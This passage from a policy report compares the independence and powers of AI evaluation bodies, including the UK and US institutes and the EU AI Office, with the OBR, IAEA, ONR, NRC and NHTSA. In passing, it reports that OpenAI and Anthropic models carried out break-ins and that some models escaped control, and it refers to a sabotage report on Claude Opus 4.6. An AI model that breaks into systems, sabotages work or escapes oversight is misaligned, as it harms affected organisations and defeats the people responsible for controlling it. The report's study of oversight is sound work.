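But American companies are foreign to Britain, so a British institute that favoured British companies could have published the same thing. AISI's candour is better evidence that it can withstand pressure from developers, because it needs their cooperation for future tests. Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1 in September, but the White House's request and AISI's own suspension of Mythos testing could explain this without retaliation.

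### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is the closest thing Britain has to a national champion in advanced AI, though it is based in London and belongs to an American company. British ministers have an interest in its success, but they would share any credit for it with the American government.

AISI is also Google DeepMind's research partner. On its website, the institute advertises a new memorandum of understanding that expands their collaboration, and says its staff include senior alumni of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the University of Oxford. Working with a developer's scientists can help an evaluator learn where to look for problems, but the evaluator could also lose joint projects if it publishes a harsh finding.

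Google's models are missing from the most prominent examples of AISI's adverse findings. Eastern Eye's account of the summer's incidents names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Transformer found that documents from OpenAI and Anthropic listed weaknesses AISI had discovered.

This is weak evidence of special treatment. AISI may not have used a Google model in the July exercise, or that model may have behaved better. Google may also have disclosed findings that neither outlet covered. And the British government has signed a friendly agreement with Anthropic too, on economic growth.

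A better test may come soon, because ministers have named Gemini 4 Argon as one of the models AISI is examining. If AISI finds a serious fault in the model, readers can compare how quickly and fully AISI reports it with how AISI treated Mythos. They would also need to know whether the research agreement lets Google comment on a draft or delay it. If AISI ever vouches for Google's withheld information, it should say whether the staff who read that information also work on the joint research.

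### Favouritism or permission?

Differences in access could explain the American pattern without any bias. Anyone can download and run a model released with open weights, so its developer cannot control who tests it. The centre ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and did not need Z.ai's permission. To see an unreleased American model, it needs the developer's cooperation, and the terms may restrict what it can publish. Even a completely neutral centre would therefore publish more about Chinese models.

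Permission does not fully explain the pattern, though. OpenAI's gpt-oss is an American model with open weights, so the centre could have tested it and published the results as freely as it did for DeepSeek, but it used gpt-oss only for comparison. A lack of open weights does not always prevent publication, either. The institutes published their Kimi K3 assessment four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights.

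The centre can evidently publish results on closed American models too. Its GLM-5.2 report includes safety results for the public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and also capability scores with some safeguards off, which the centre could hardly have obtained without the companies' help. Companies may be happy for it to publish high scores but much less happy for it to list weaknesses. However, AISI also depends on voluntary access, and it has published serious findings about a named American model. AISI's agreements may give it more freedom to publish, or it may have been more willing to use the freedom it has.

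The White House's instructions explain more of the pattern than permission does, because the Action Plan specifically asked for reports on Chinese models. That priority does not require anyone to soften a finding about an American company, but it still makes the public record lopsided. Readers learn about Chinese models' faults in detail, and about American models' faults mostly when a Chinese model has done worse.

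The administration also does not favour all American companies equally. It had a bitter dispute with Anthropic, so officials might have welcomed a bad result for that company. In the GLM-5.2 report, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% to GPT-5.5's 41% on one cyber benchmark and 66% to GPT-5.5's 71% on another. This gives no reason to think that the dispute affected the measurements, though it is only one report and it concerns capability.

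Staff who are pressured to change a finding now have less written protection. In August 2026, the Commerce Department removed explicit prohibitions on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to a letter to Lutnick from Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator. Wyden was mainly concerned about census and economic data, but he included NIST among the agencies at risk. The change does not show that anyone interfered with an AI evaluation.

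### The records that would settle it

The most useful record would be a complete list of the models the centre has tested, with the date and result of each test and whether the centre published it. Suppose it tested 40 American models and found serious faults in 20. If confidentiality terms blocked four out of five reports regardless of the result, the centre would publish about four reassuring reports and four critical ones. If officials blocked only the critical reports, it would publish all 20 reassuring ones.

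The list would also have to show who stopped each unpublished report. Developers are more likely to approve the release of favourable reports, so their choices could produce the same pattern without any political interference. Open-weight models help separate the two explanations because no developer can veto a report on them. If the centre published faults in Chinese open models but withheld similar findings about American ones, developers' refusals could not explain the difference.

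Publication dates would reveal favouritism through delay. The centre published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model's release, and its evaluation of Kimi K3 after seven days. If comparable findings about American models took six months, the delay should have to be explained. Graders could check the scoring by marking the models' answers again without knowing which country they came from. Comparing the scientists' drafts with the published version would show whether anyone had softened the wording.

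The administration has resisted releasing even more basic information. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, it declined to produce key documents about its testing framework, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

Congress may have more success. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the incoming Democratic majorities seem eager to investigate technology companies and issue subpoenas. A committee could examine the centre's list in private and publish only how many American and how many Chinese models had serious faults, and how many of those findings were made public. These totals would answer much of the question without exposing trade secrets.

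## Is the EU AI Office more credible because it has legal powers?

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information from developers that the British and American institutes can only request. A developer that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union risks a large fine if it gives the office misleading answers. The office is therefore more likely to see the evidence that a developer withholds from the public. But the European Commission makes the office's decisions, and it also wants European AI companies to succeed.

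### An office inside the Commission

Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise developers of general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. It also leaves the Commission free to organise itself as it likes. The article does not give the office its own budget or a right to publish against the Commission's wishes.

The commissioner in charge is Henna Virkkunen, executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, security and democracy. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy* (October 2025), she announced a European Frontier AI initiative with EU-wide competitions to develop frontier models. The AI Office also promotes European AI companies itself. In the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for European AI providers*, it invited them to present their products to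 a network of digital innovation hubs.

Article 70 of the Act requires each member state's authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", though it does not prescribe fixed terms or limits on dismissal. The Act contains no equivalent requirement for the AI Office.

The EU treaties partly make up for this, because they forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. The French president could not lawfully order the Commission to go easy on Mistral, the French company that is Europe's nearest equivalent to a national champion in advanced AI. But this protects the Commission from national capitals, not the office from the Commission. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, still thinks the office needs a guarantee of "operational independence", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans.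 Will they?*

### From a letter to a fine

Under Article 91, the Commission can require documents and any other information it needs to check that a developer complies with the Act. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. Under Article 93, it can make a developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

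The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the infrastructure that runs it, up to the level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators looked at. METR had no comparable powers when it reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Evaluators with these powers could examine the internal workings of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

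The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In one set, it asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. In another, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

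Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, reports that the office titled them "Simple request for information". The difference affects how soon a company can be fined for not answering. Companies have a duty to answer, but the Commission would send a second request before imposing a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

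In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) connected the AI Office's requests to the summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models. According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents that the office judged insufficient. An institute without legal powers could only have accepted the documents or complained about them.

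The companies answered, but the office did not get a full account. On November 6 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe and which models had caused them. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The office cannot use legal powers to obtain records that a developer never made, and Virkkunen said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

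It is also unclear how far the Act covers incidents during testing. Some lawyers think it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing, but begins to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the courts reject that exception for escaped models, developers could lawfully refuse to hand over some of their most revealing evidence, because many dangerous behaviours first appear in internal tests.

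### The reports that Brussels receives

The office can see unpublished material without waiting for an incident. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing that they comply with the Act, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Signatories with the most advanced models send the office a safety framework for managing severe risks and a report on each model. In its guidelines, the European Commission tells them to send these documents through a confidential channel.

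The Code calls for unredacted versions of these documents, except where national security law requires redactions. Signatories can publish summaries that leave out sensitive commercial information and details whose disclosure would weaken a safeguard, and they need to publish only where this helps to assess or reduce serious risks. The office should therefore routinely hold both the full and public versions of a safety case, as an attester needs to.

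The national security exception matters most for American developers, because US law could keep some passages out of the European version too. The Code also does not require a developer's report to repeat everything in its other documents. The office might have a full report on Opus 4.6 and still lack the text behind the sabotage report's footnote, unless it requested that text.

The office may also receive reports that it cannot check. In November, the Future Society and other groups pointed out in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission has started on this by building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But the office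 had only about 125 staff in the autumn. Earlier in the year, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

### Could the office vouch for a redaction?

Article 78 obliges the Commission to protect intellectual property, trade secrets and source code that it obtains under the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*). This would normally stop the office from publishing the text behind Anthropic's footnote. It probably would not stop the office from telling the public that the text supports Anthropic's claim, because doing so need not reveal anything confidential. However, the Act does not require such a statement or provide a procedure for making one.

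An adverse finding would be harder to publish. If the office announced that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 differed more than Anthropic had claimed, Anthropic could argue that the announcement revealed something about its training methods. METR published a similar doubt, but Anthropic had agreed to that review and did not object. The confidentiality rules could therefore make the office's public statements more favourable than its private findings, even if no politician interfered.

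Oxford Law Blogs (2025) published a broader criticism of Article 78, arguing that a company can often obstruct access merely by asserting that something is a trade secret. The Commission's regulation of July 2026 partly addresses this. The Commission can require a company to justify each confidentiality claim, mark its redactions clearly and describe each redacted passage without revealing confidential information. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also reject a claim or find an overriding interest in disclosure. The company then has a week to object, after which the Commission may issue a reasoned decision and disclose the text no sooner than a week after notifying the company.

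This procedure is close to the check that readers of a redacted safety report need. The Commission could demand reasons for a label and overrule a bad one, whereas METR could only report the label it found to be wrong. But the procedure applies only after the Commission has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine, so it does not cover the ordinary reports that companies submit under the Code. Its main use is to decide what an accused company and the readers of a final decision may see.

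There is a precedent for an official body judging secrecy claims. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a case about automated credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company relying on trade secrets must show the disputed information to the competent authority or court, which then weighs the interests on each side. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) considers this approach for the Act's transparency rules. The authority or court would decide whether a passage should stay secret, but someone would still need to tell the public whether the passage supports the developer's safety claim.

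The Act's other safeguards mostly protect developers. Before the Commission can fine a company, it has to send its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and let outside lawyers and experts see the file. The company can then go to court. These are sensible protections against unfair accusations, but if the office wrongly reassured the public, the developer would have no reason to sue and outsiders would not have the documents that showed the mistake.

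### Sixty experts

The scientific panel is the Act's main source of outside expertise on these models. The Commission appointed its 60 members in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Most work in universities. They serve in a personal capacity, publish declarations of interest and sign confidentiality undertakings. On October 9 the panel held a special meeting to discuss models that had escaped control and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

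Besides advising, the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The alert has to name the developer and give reasons, and the Commission may then use its powers to investigate. The panel can also ask the Commission, with reasons, to request information from a developer, but the Commission decides whether to do so.

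An alert gives a scientist a way to raise concerns without going to the press. If the Commission ignored it, the Parliament could later ask about the written record. However, the alert goes to the AI Office rather than the public, and the Commission has no duty to act on it. The Commission also chooses the panel's members and can decline to renew them, so they have some reason not to antagonise it.

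Panel members could be useful as second readers. The July regulation lets the Commission appoint them directly to evaluate a model, which could give them the same access as its own staff. When the Commission appoints any outside evaluator, it has to consider whether the evaluator shares owners, managers or staff with developers, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. These tests mainly concern independence from industry. The only one that involves the Commission is whether it has hired the expert for evaluations before.

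### Washington, Paris and Brussels

The Commission has reasons to be either too lenient or too harsh with American developers. The New Indian Express reports that an unnamed EU official told AFP the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers on American firms because Europe depends on their technology. Trade pressure could also encourage leniency. In September 2025, after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, Trump threatened a trade investigation that could have led to tariffs.

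The Commission has not simply given in. According to etailment, it fined Google another €890 million in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act. That is better evidence that it is willing to confront an American company than anything it has yet done under the AI Act, where it had announced no fines by late November. But a harsh finding about Anthropic or OpenAI might threaten Europe's access to a frontier model, which a fine over search results does not.

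That threat is real because American law can block the European power to demand access. In the spring, Virkkunen said that access to models would become mandatory in August where necessary, according to Agence Europe. Yet the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US export control orders, and the official who spoke to AFP admitted that this could happen again. The Act also gives the Commission less leverage over a model that its developer does not offer in Europe. When Mythos 5.1 came out, nobody outside the United States had it, so Anthropic had nothing to withdraw from the European market.

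Pressure to favour European companies is harder to see. Public support for frontier AI gives the Commission a stake in firms such as Mistral, but no public evidence shows that the office has treated Mistral leniently. The Commission has not named the companies that received its August requests, although doing so would reveal no trade secrets, so readers cannot check whether Mistral had to answer the same safety questions as OpenAI.

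The delays in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, are only limited evidence of political pressure on the AI Office. They moved the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (The Legal 500, 2026) reports that the package did not postpone the powers over general-purpose models and that it added enforcement tools. But the episode shows that a commissioner's assurance does little to bind the Commission. *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported Virkkunen's statement in September 2025 that she opposed a delay. Two months later, the Commission proposed one.

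The conflicting pressures make the office's statements harder to interpret. An endorsement of an American developer might reflect fear of Washington, and criticism of one might help a European competitor.

### Better evidence, same spokesman

Compulsory access addresses one of the most serious weaknesses of METR's reviews. A developer could legally keep unfavourable evidence from METR, but one that misleads the Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover. The Commission can also examine the model instead of relying on the developer's description. In the earlier worked example, such access could turn the honest but poorly informed attester into the neutral one, but it would not correct the attester that leaned towards the developer.

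The Commission has so far disclosed little of the information it obtains. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AFP that "you can feel safe at home in Europe" because of the Act's safeguards. The Commission also said the rules had already forced developers to hand over information, but Regnier would not give details. His assurance did not refer to any particular model or claim, so nobody could check it against the documents. Virkkunen was more candid in November, when she admitted that the Commission did not have a complete picture, though this also helped justify her new questions to the companies. In both cases, the Commission's political side told the public about evidence that only its officials had read.

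## How does the law protect independent regulators and statutory inspectors?

The AI Office can make developers hand over evidence, but no law obliges it to tell the public what that evidence shows. The closest parallels to an attester are two bodies that examine confidential information and report their conclusions publicly. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) reads the government's confidential estimates of what its tax and spending policies will cost and must publish its verdict. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites in confidence and then states publicly whether nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use.

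Three other agencies help show which legal protections matter. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) license and inspect nuclear sites. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) crash-tests cars. It answers to a cabinet secretary, much as the American AI centre does, but it publishes its methods and results.

### The Office for Budget Responsibility

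Until 2010 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, made the official forecasts for the economy and the public finances. According to *Policy costings and our forecast* (2014), from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), civil servants helped, but their views did not bind him. The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* gave the job to the OBR and made it a separate legal body.

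The Chancellor appoints the three people who lead it, but only with the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee. They serve for five years and can be reappointed once. The Act's first schedule lists the grounds for dismissal, which include bankruptcy, misconduct and being unable or unwilling to do the job. Another is failing to comply with the terms of appointment, some of which the Chancellor sets. But dismissal also needs the committee's consent, so a Chancellor who invented a pretext would have to persuade MPs to accept it.

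The Act also gives the OBR "complete discretion" in how it performs its main duty, reporting on whether the public finances are sustainable. The Treasury can give it guidance, but not about its methods. The OBR has a right to any government information it reasonably needs, unless another law prevents disclosure, and can require officials to explain that information. It must publish its reports and lay them before Parliament. Under HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026), the OBR can choose whether to ask the Treasury to comment on its analysis.

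The OBR's funding is less well protected. The Act lets the Treasury pay the OBR whatever the Treasury considers appropriate. The Charter promises funding at least three years ahead, which makes it harder to punish the OBR with a sudden cut, but the Treasury can rewrite the Charter if the Commons approves.

The government can also change what the OBR must report on. The OBR used to judge twice a year whether the government was keeping to its own fiscal rules. After ministers changed the Charter and proposed a change to the Act, the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* of March 2026 contained no such judgement. Ministers made this change openly and through Parliament, which is very different from privately instructing the OBR to leave something out.

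### One certification

The OBR's certification of policy costings is the part of its work that most resembles attestation. The Treasury claims that a measure, such as a new tax, will raise or cost a certain amount each year. The department responsible sends the OBR a confidential "costing note" detailing the policy and the reasoning behind the estimate. OBR staff question the department's analysts and the officials who would run the policy, and ask for changes. They settle some difficult cases in formal meetings they call star chambers.

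The OBR then announces that it agrees the estimate is "reasonable and central", that it disagrees, or that it had too little time or information to judge. If it disagrees, it uses its own figure in the forecast and explains why.

For the October 2026 Budget, the Treasury sent the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) a draft policy package on September 25 and its final decisions on October 20. The OBR finished its forecast on October 22 and published it on October 28. The Chancellor and an agreed list of advisers and officials read a near-final draft six days before publication. They had time to object but could not stop publication. According to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* of October 2026, the names on the list and a log of the OBR's contacts with ministers and their advisers are public. The three members of the OBR's Budget Responsibility Committee also declared that they had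 received all the information they asked for and had not been pressured to change their conclusions.

The OBR declined to certify the estimate for one measure because the government had made small changes to the measure after the certification deadline, although the OBR had no concerns about the method. It used the government's figure provisionally and promised to revisit it at the next forecast. A developer that kept training a model after an attester had reviewed it would create the same problem, because the attestation would describe a version that no longer existed.

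The OBR rarely refuses to certify a costing. By March 2014 it had withheld a verdict only once and had never needed to replace a Treasury estimate with its own. Its record of past costings shows three measures it could not certify in October 2018 and two more in March 2022. The OBR asks for changes to many of the drafts, so departments correct some bad estimates before anyone else sees them. The high approval rate therefore does not by itself show that the OBR leans towards endorsement.

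Readers cannot tell from the verdicts how many bad estimates the OBR caught. The OBR also keeps its scrutiny of abandoned policies confidential, and it receives many more costing notes than the government uses. But the Treasury publishes the assumptions and methods behind each estimate, as it did in the *Supporting documents for Budget 2025*, and the OBR publishes a database of how uncertain it thinks each estimate is. Tax receipts can also show later that an estimate was wrong. In 2013 the OBR cut its estimate of what a tax agreement with Switzerland would raise, after the Swiss authorities provided new evidence.

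The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is in a harder position than an AI institute in that it checks claims made by the government that funds it. But its position is easier in that the files also belong to the government, so Parliament could open them without overriding any company's trade secrets.

The Act originally let the Chancellor decide when to ask the OBR for a forecast. In September 2022, the Chancellor announced large tax cuts without asking for one, as the Institute for Government recounts. Under a later amendment, the OBR must prepare a report, even without a request, if ministers announce measures worth at least 1% of GDP that no forecast has covered. The rule exempts temporary responses to emergencies, but the OBR can override the exemption if it reasonably disagrees that there is an emergency.

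### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA's Statute, in force since 1957, forbids staff to take instructions from anyone outside the agency, and member countries promise not to try to influence them. Staff may not reveal industrial secrets they learn at work. A Board of Governors drawn from 35 countries appoints the director general for four years, with the approval of a conference of all the members. The director general works under the Board's control, so governments run the agency together, although none of them may give orders to an inspector.

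The International Atomic Energy Agency gets its access from treaties. Countries that have promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons must accept inspections, called safeguards, of all their nuclear material. The standard safeguards agreement makes some concessions to secrecy. A country can object to an individual inspector, though the agency's Board may step in if the country keeps refusing inspectors. It can also require the agency to examine especially sensitive design information on the country's own premises, so that no copy leaves. An AI developer could offer an attester the same terms for details of how it trains its models.

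### One safeguards conclusion

Suppose a country stores plutonium in 100 cans, each holding about 2 kg. The example is invented, but the IAEA does use 8 kg as the amount of plutonium from which someone might be able to make a nuclear bomb.

The country first tells the agency how the store is laid out, and then reports every change in its stock. Inspectors use these reports to work out the *material unaccounted for*:

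opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If the store held 190 kg at the start of the year, received 30 kg, shipped 20 kg and held 199.8 kg at the end, 0.2 kg is unaccounted for. Small weighing errors could explain a gap of that size, but not one of 8 kg.

The books can also balance when material is missing. An operator who emptied four cans and recorded them as full would have nothing unaccounted for. Inspectors therefore measure some of the cans themselves. If they choose 50 of the 100 at random and always recognise an empty one, their chance of missing all four is

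(50 × 49 × 48 × 47) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ≈ 6%.

The repeat measurements in Gujarat served the same purpose for pollution audits. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone has touched the cans between visits.

The agency's analysts then compare the results with the country's other declarations, satellite images and any other information they have, and ask the country to explain any inconsistencies. Finally, the agency draws a conclusion for the year, in standard wording that depends on how much it could check. If a country has accepted only the standard agreement, the agency can conclude at most that the country's "declared" nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. To conclude that "all" of it did, the agency needs the wider access that countries grant under an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol, and must have found no sign of undeclared material or activities. In the five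 countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and Britain, the conclusion covers only selected facilities.

This vocabulary makes the limits of an inspection clear. A reader who sees "declared" knows that the agency is not vouching for what the country may have left out. An AI institute with voluntary access could honestly offer a conclusion similar to the one for nuclear-weapon states.

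Publication is less independent than inspection. The director general sends the detailed annual report to the Board in confidence, and the Board authorises the release of a short public statement with the conclusions. If inspectors find that a country has broken its agreement, the Statute requires the director general to pass their report to the Board, which must report any violation it finds to the UN Security Council. But the Board's members are governments, and they decide by vote whether the evidence amounts to a violation, so a formal accusation needs political approval even though an inspector's measurements do not.

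### Two nuclear regulators

Under Britain's Energy Act 2013, a minister appoints the chair and other non-executive members of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The minister can give ONR general directions but may not direct how it uses its regulatory powers in a particular case, except for reasons of national security. No such rule protects the British AI institute. If Parliament copied the rule for AI, the national security exception would matter a great deal, because governments now treat many questions about advanced models as matters of national security.

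ONR's inspectors have the usual powers of a statutory inspector. They can enter a site, take samples and copies of documents, require people to answer questions, and order dangerous work to stop. Almost all of ONR's money comes from fees that the nuclear industry has to pay, so the regulator depends little on the annual budget. A company cannot cut its fee because it dislikes a finding.

ONR also does something close to attestation when a company asks it to assess a new reactor design. The company publishes its safety case without the commercially sensitive and security-sensitive parts. ONR reads the full version, publishes its own assessments, and then states whether the design is suitable for construction in Britain. The public can then compare the redacted safety case with the judgement of a regulator that has read the full version.

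The American regulator relies more on the protection of its leaders. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them for staggered five-year terms. The Act allows the president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, although the force of that limit has been disputed since 2025. The president also picks one of the commissioners as chair, and can choose a different commissioner as chair at any time.

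A five-member commission is harder for a president to pressure than a single director, because the president has to influence a majority to change the outcome and any commissioner who disagrees can explain why in public. The three AI institutes have no comparable group of decision makers.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long had a procedure for redactions. A company that wants to keep part of a submission secret has to mark the passage and submit a sworn statement explaining why disclosure would harm it. The NRC then decides whether the passage contains a trade secret. If it does, the NRC still has to weigh the harm to the company against the public's right to understand the basis for the agency's regulatory decision. The procedure covers ordinary applications, unlike the European Commission's similar one.

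Congress also provided for a second review of the NRC's decisions. In 1957 it wrote an expert committee, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, into law, required it to review reactor applications, and made its reports public except for classified material. If the NRC's staff overlooked a serious weakness, the committee could point it out in a report that the NRC had no right to suppress.

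### The crash-test agency

NHTSA has little of this protection, because it is part of the Department of Transportation and its head serves at the president's pleasure. Yet its crash tests give politicians few chances to alter a result. According to the Associated Press, the agency runs cars with dummies inside into walls, analyses the data and publishes it. Its procedures specify details such as the car's speed and the dummies' position, so a manufacturer knows in advance how the agency will turn the measurements into a star rating.

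The agency buys the cars, so it does not need the manufacturer's permission to test them. A rival company or an insurers' laboratory can buy the same model and repeat the test. If the Transportation Secretary wanted an American car to receive an extra star, officials would have to either publish false data that other engineers could check or change the method for every manufacturer.

Open methods protect the result of a test, but a politician could still cut the number of tests, delay a tougher one or choose which models to test. The US AI centre's focus on Chinese models shows how much that choice can matter.

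NHTSA's investigations of possible defects are a better comparison for attestation than its crash tests. They rely partly on internal company records, and the agency can keep trade secrets in those records confidential. Outsiders cannot repeat an investigation as they can a crash test, so they have to rely more on the agency's judgement. NHTSA's experience is therefore more useful to an AI institute that tests models than to one that reads withheld documents.

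### The eight bodies compared

The table sets out the legal position of each body, and adds reported practice where the law is silent.

| Body | Appointment and removal | Direction in individual cases | Budget | Power to compel access | Publication control | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBR | Five-year terms; MPs must consent to appointment and dismissal | "Complete discretion" in law | Treasury decides, at least three years ahead | Yes, to government information | OBR, with a duty to publish | Parliament; outside review every five years |
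| IAEA | Four-year term; member countries choose the head | No country may instruct staff, but the Board controls the head | Member countries | Yes, under treaties | Board releases the annual statement | Member countries; little public access to evidence |
| ONR | Minister appoints the chair | Barred, except for national security | Mostly industry fees | Yes | ONR, within secrecy rules | Parliament and courts |
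| NRC | Five-year terms; limits on dismissal, now disputed | Commissioners decide by vote | Congress, mostly recovered through fees | Yes | NRC, which must justify secrecy | Congress, courts and an expert committee |
| NHTSA | Head serves at the president's pleasure | No firm barrier | Congress | Yes, and it can buy the cars | NHTSA; crash-test data are public | Anyone with a laboratory can repeat a crash test |
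| CAISSI | Administration can dismiss the head at once | No barrier | Congress; $10 million a year | No | Administration; officials reportedly halted reports | Congress, limited by confidentiality |
| AISI | No protection in law | No barrier | Ministers | No | Ministers could intervene; it publishes in practice | Parliamentary committees |
| AI Office | Commission decides | Governments may not instruct the Commission, which directs the office | Part of the Commission's budget | Yes | Commission | European Parliament, courts and a scientific panel |

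None of the five older bodies does well on every criterion. The OBR depends on the Treasury for money, the IAEA on a board of governments for publication, and NHTSA on the president for its head. Unlike them, the US centre and the British institute have no firm legal protection on any of the first five criteria, apart from Congress's control of the American budget. The AI Office matches the older bodies only on access.

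### Protecting people and protecting findings

Fixed terms, limits on dismissal and secure funding protect the people who make a finding by removing a reason to fear reprisal. If Collin Burns had been given the same legal protection as the chair of the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, the White House could have removed him after four days only on a ground listed in law and with the agreement of a legislative committee.

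These protections do not control what happens to a report after it is finished. A minister could still refuse to publish a highly critical assessment by a director with a guaranteed five-year term. The protections also do little to stop a government from appointing someone who already shares its views, and the law will then protect that person from the next government.

Other rules protect the finding. The OBR must publish its findings, so a Chancellor who dislikes one cannot lawfully keep it secret. The Treasury cannot prescribe the OBR's methods, which stops it from getting a more favourable answer by ordering a different calculation. ONR's protection from direction in particular cases applies earlier, while inspectors are still forming their conclusions. The IAEA's standard wording leaves less room to soften a conclusion, because governments would notice if "all" became "declared". NHTSA's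 findings are protected mainly by published data.

Rules about the finding help readers who cannot see the evidence, because a breach is often visible. Journalists would notice the same day if the OBR published no verdict on a Budget measure, but outsiders cannot tell whether a director softened a sentence out of fear. Applied to the earlier worked example, a duty to publish makes silence informative, while job security makes an attester less likely to slant its findings.

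A duty to publish could make matters worse on its own. Ministers who cannot suppress critical reports have more reason to prevent them from being written, and they could do so if they controlled the director's job. The OBR's design avoids this by combining the duty with limits on dismissal. The combination matters more for an institute that attests to AI developers' confidential information than for NHTSA, because outsiders can buy a car and test it themselves but cannot get the confidential files.

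### Where the comparison strains

The IAEA can add up a country's plutonium and look for a gap, because plutonium does not appear or vanish without a physical explanation. There is no comparable measure for the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 is similar enough to Opus 4.5 to share its good record. Two honest attesters could read the same account of the models' training and disagree, as METR and Anthropic partly did. Even an institute as independent as the OBR would have to decide what counts as similar, and critics could attribute any answer to politics.

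At a factory that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error would be 80 kg, ten times the amount that concerns the IAEA. This is one reason the agency also relies on cameras, seals and frequent visits. AI evaluators have similar reasons to use several weak kinds of evidence together, but they have much less experience of how the errors combine.

Inspection is possible without settled standards. ONR asks a reactor's operator to argue that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, then judges that argument against published principles rather than checking the reactor against one long list of technical requirements. Anthropic's risk reports have a similar form. But ONR's inspectors can draw on decades of accidents, failed components and operating records, while Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6 relied on a few months' use of its predecessor.

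A more practical obstacle is how quickly AI models change. British nuclear sites usually go through a full safety review every ten years, whereas the US centre was using Opus 4.8 for comparison only months after Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. An attester that took a year over each case would mostly describe models that customers had stopped using.

The OBR shows that a legally protected body can work quickly. It had about five weeks to scrutinise many measures between the Treasury's first package and publication in October. This was possible because both sides had agreed the timetable and the form of the evidence in advance, and because the Treasury knew that the OBR might not certify a measure that was changed late. No law gives an AI institute similar power over a model's release date, so a developer can launch the model before the institute has finished its review.

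## Have regulators and inspectors kept their independence under political pressure?

Fixed terms and limits on dismissal are tested only when a politician wants to get around them. Political scientists have studied many European regulators for signs of this. In the United States, the Trump administration challenged several of the main protections in its first year and a half.

### European regulators and their chiefs

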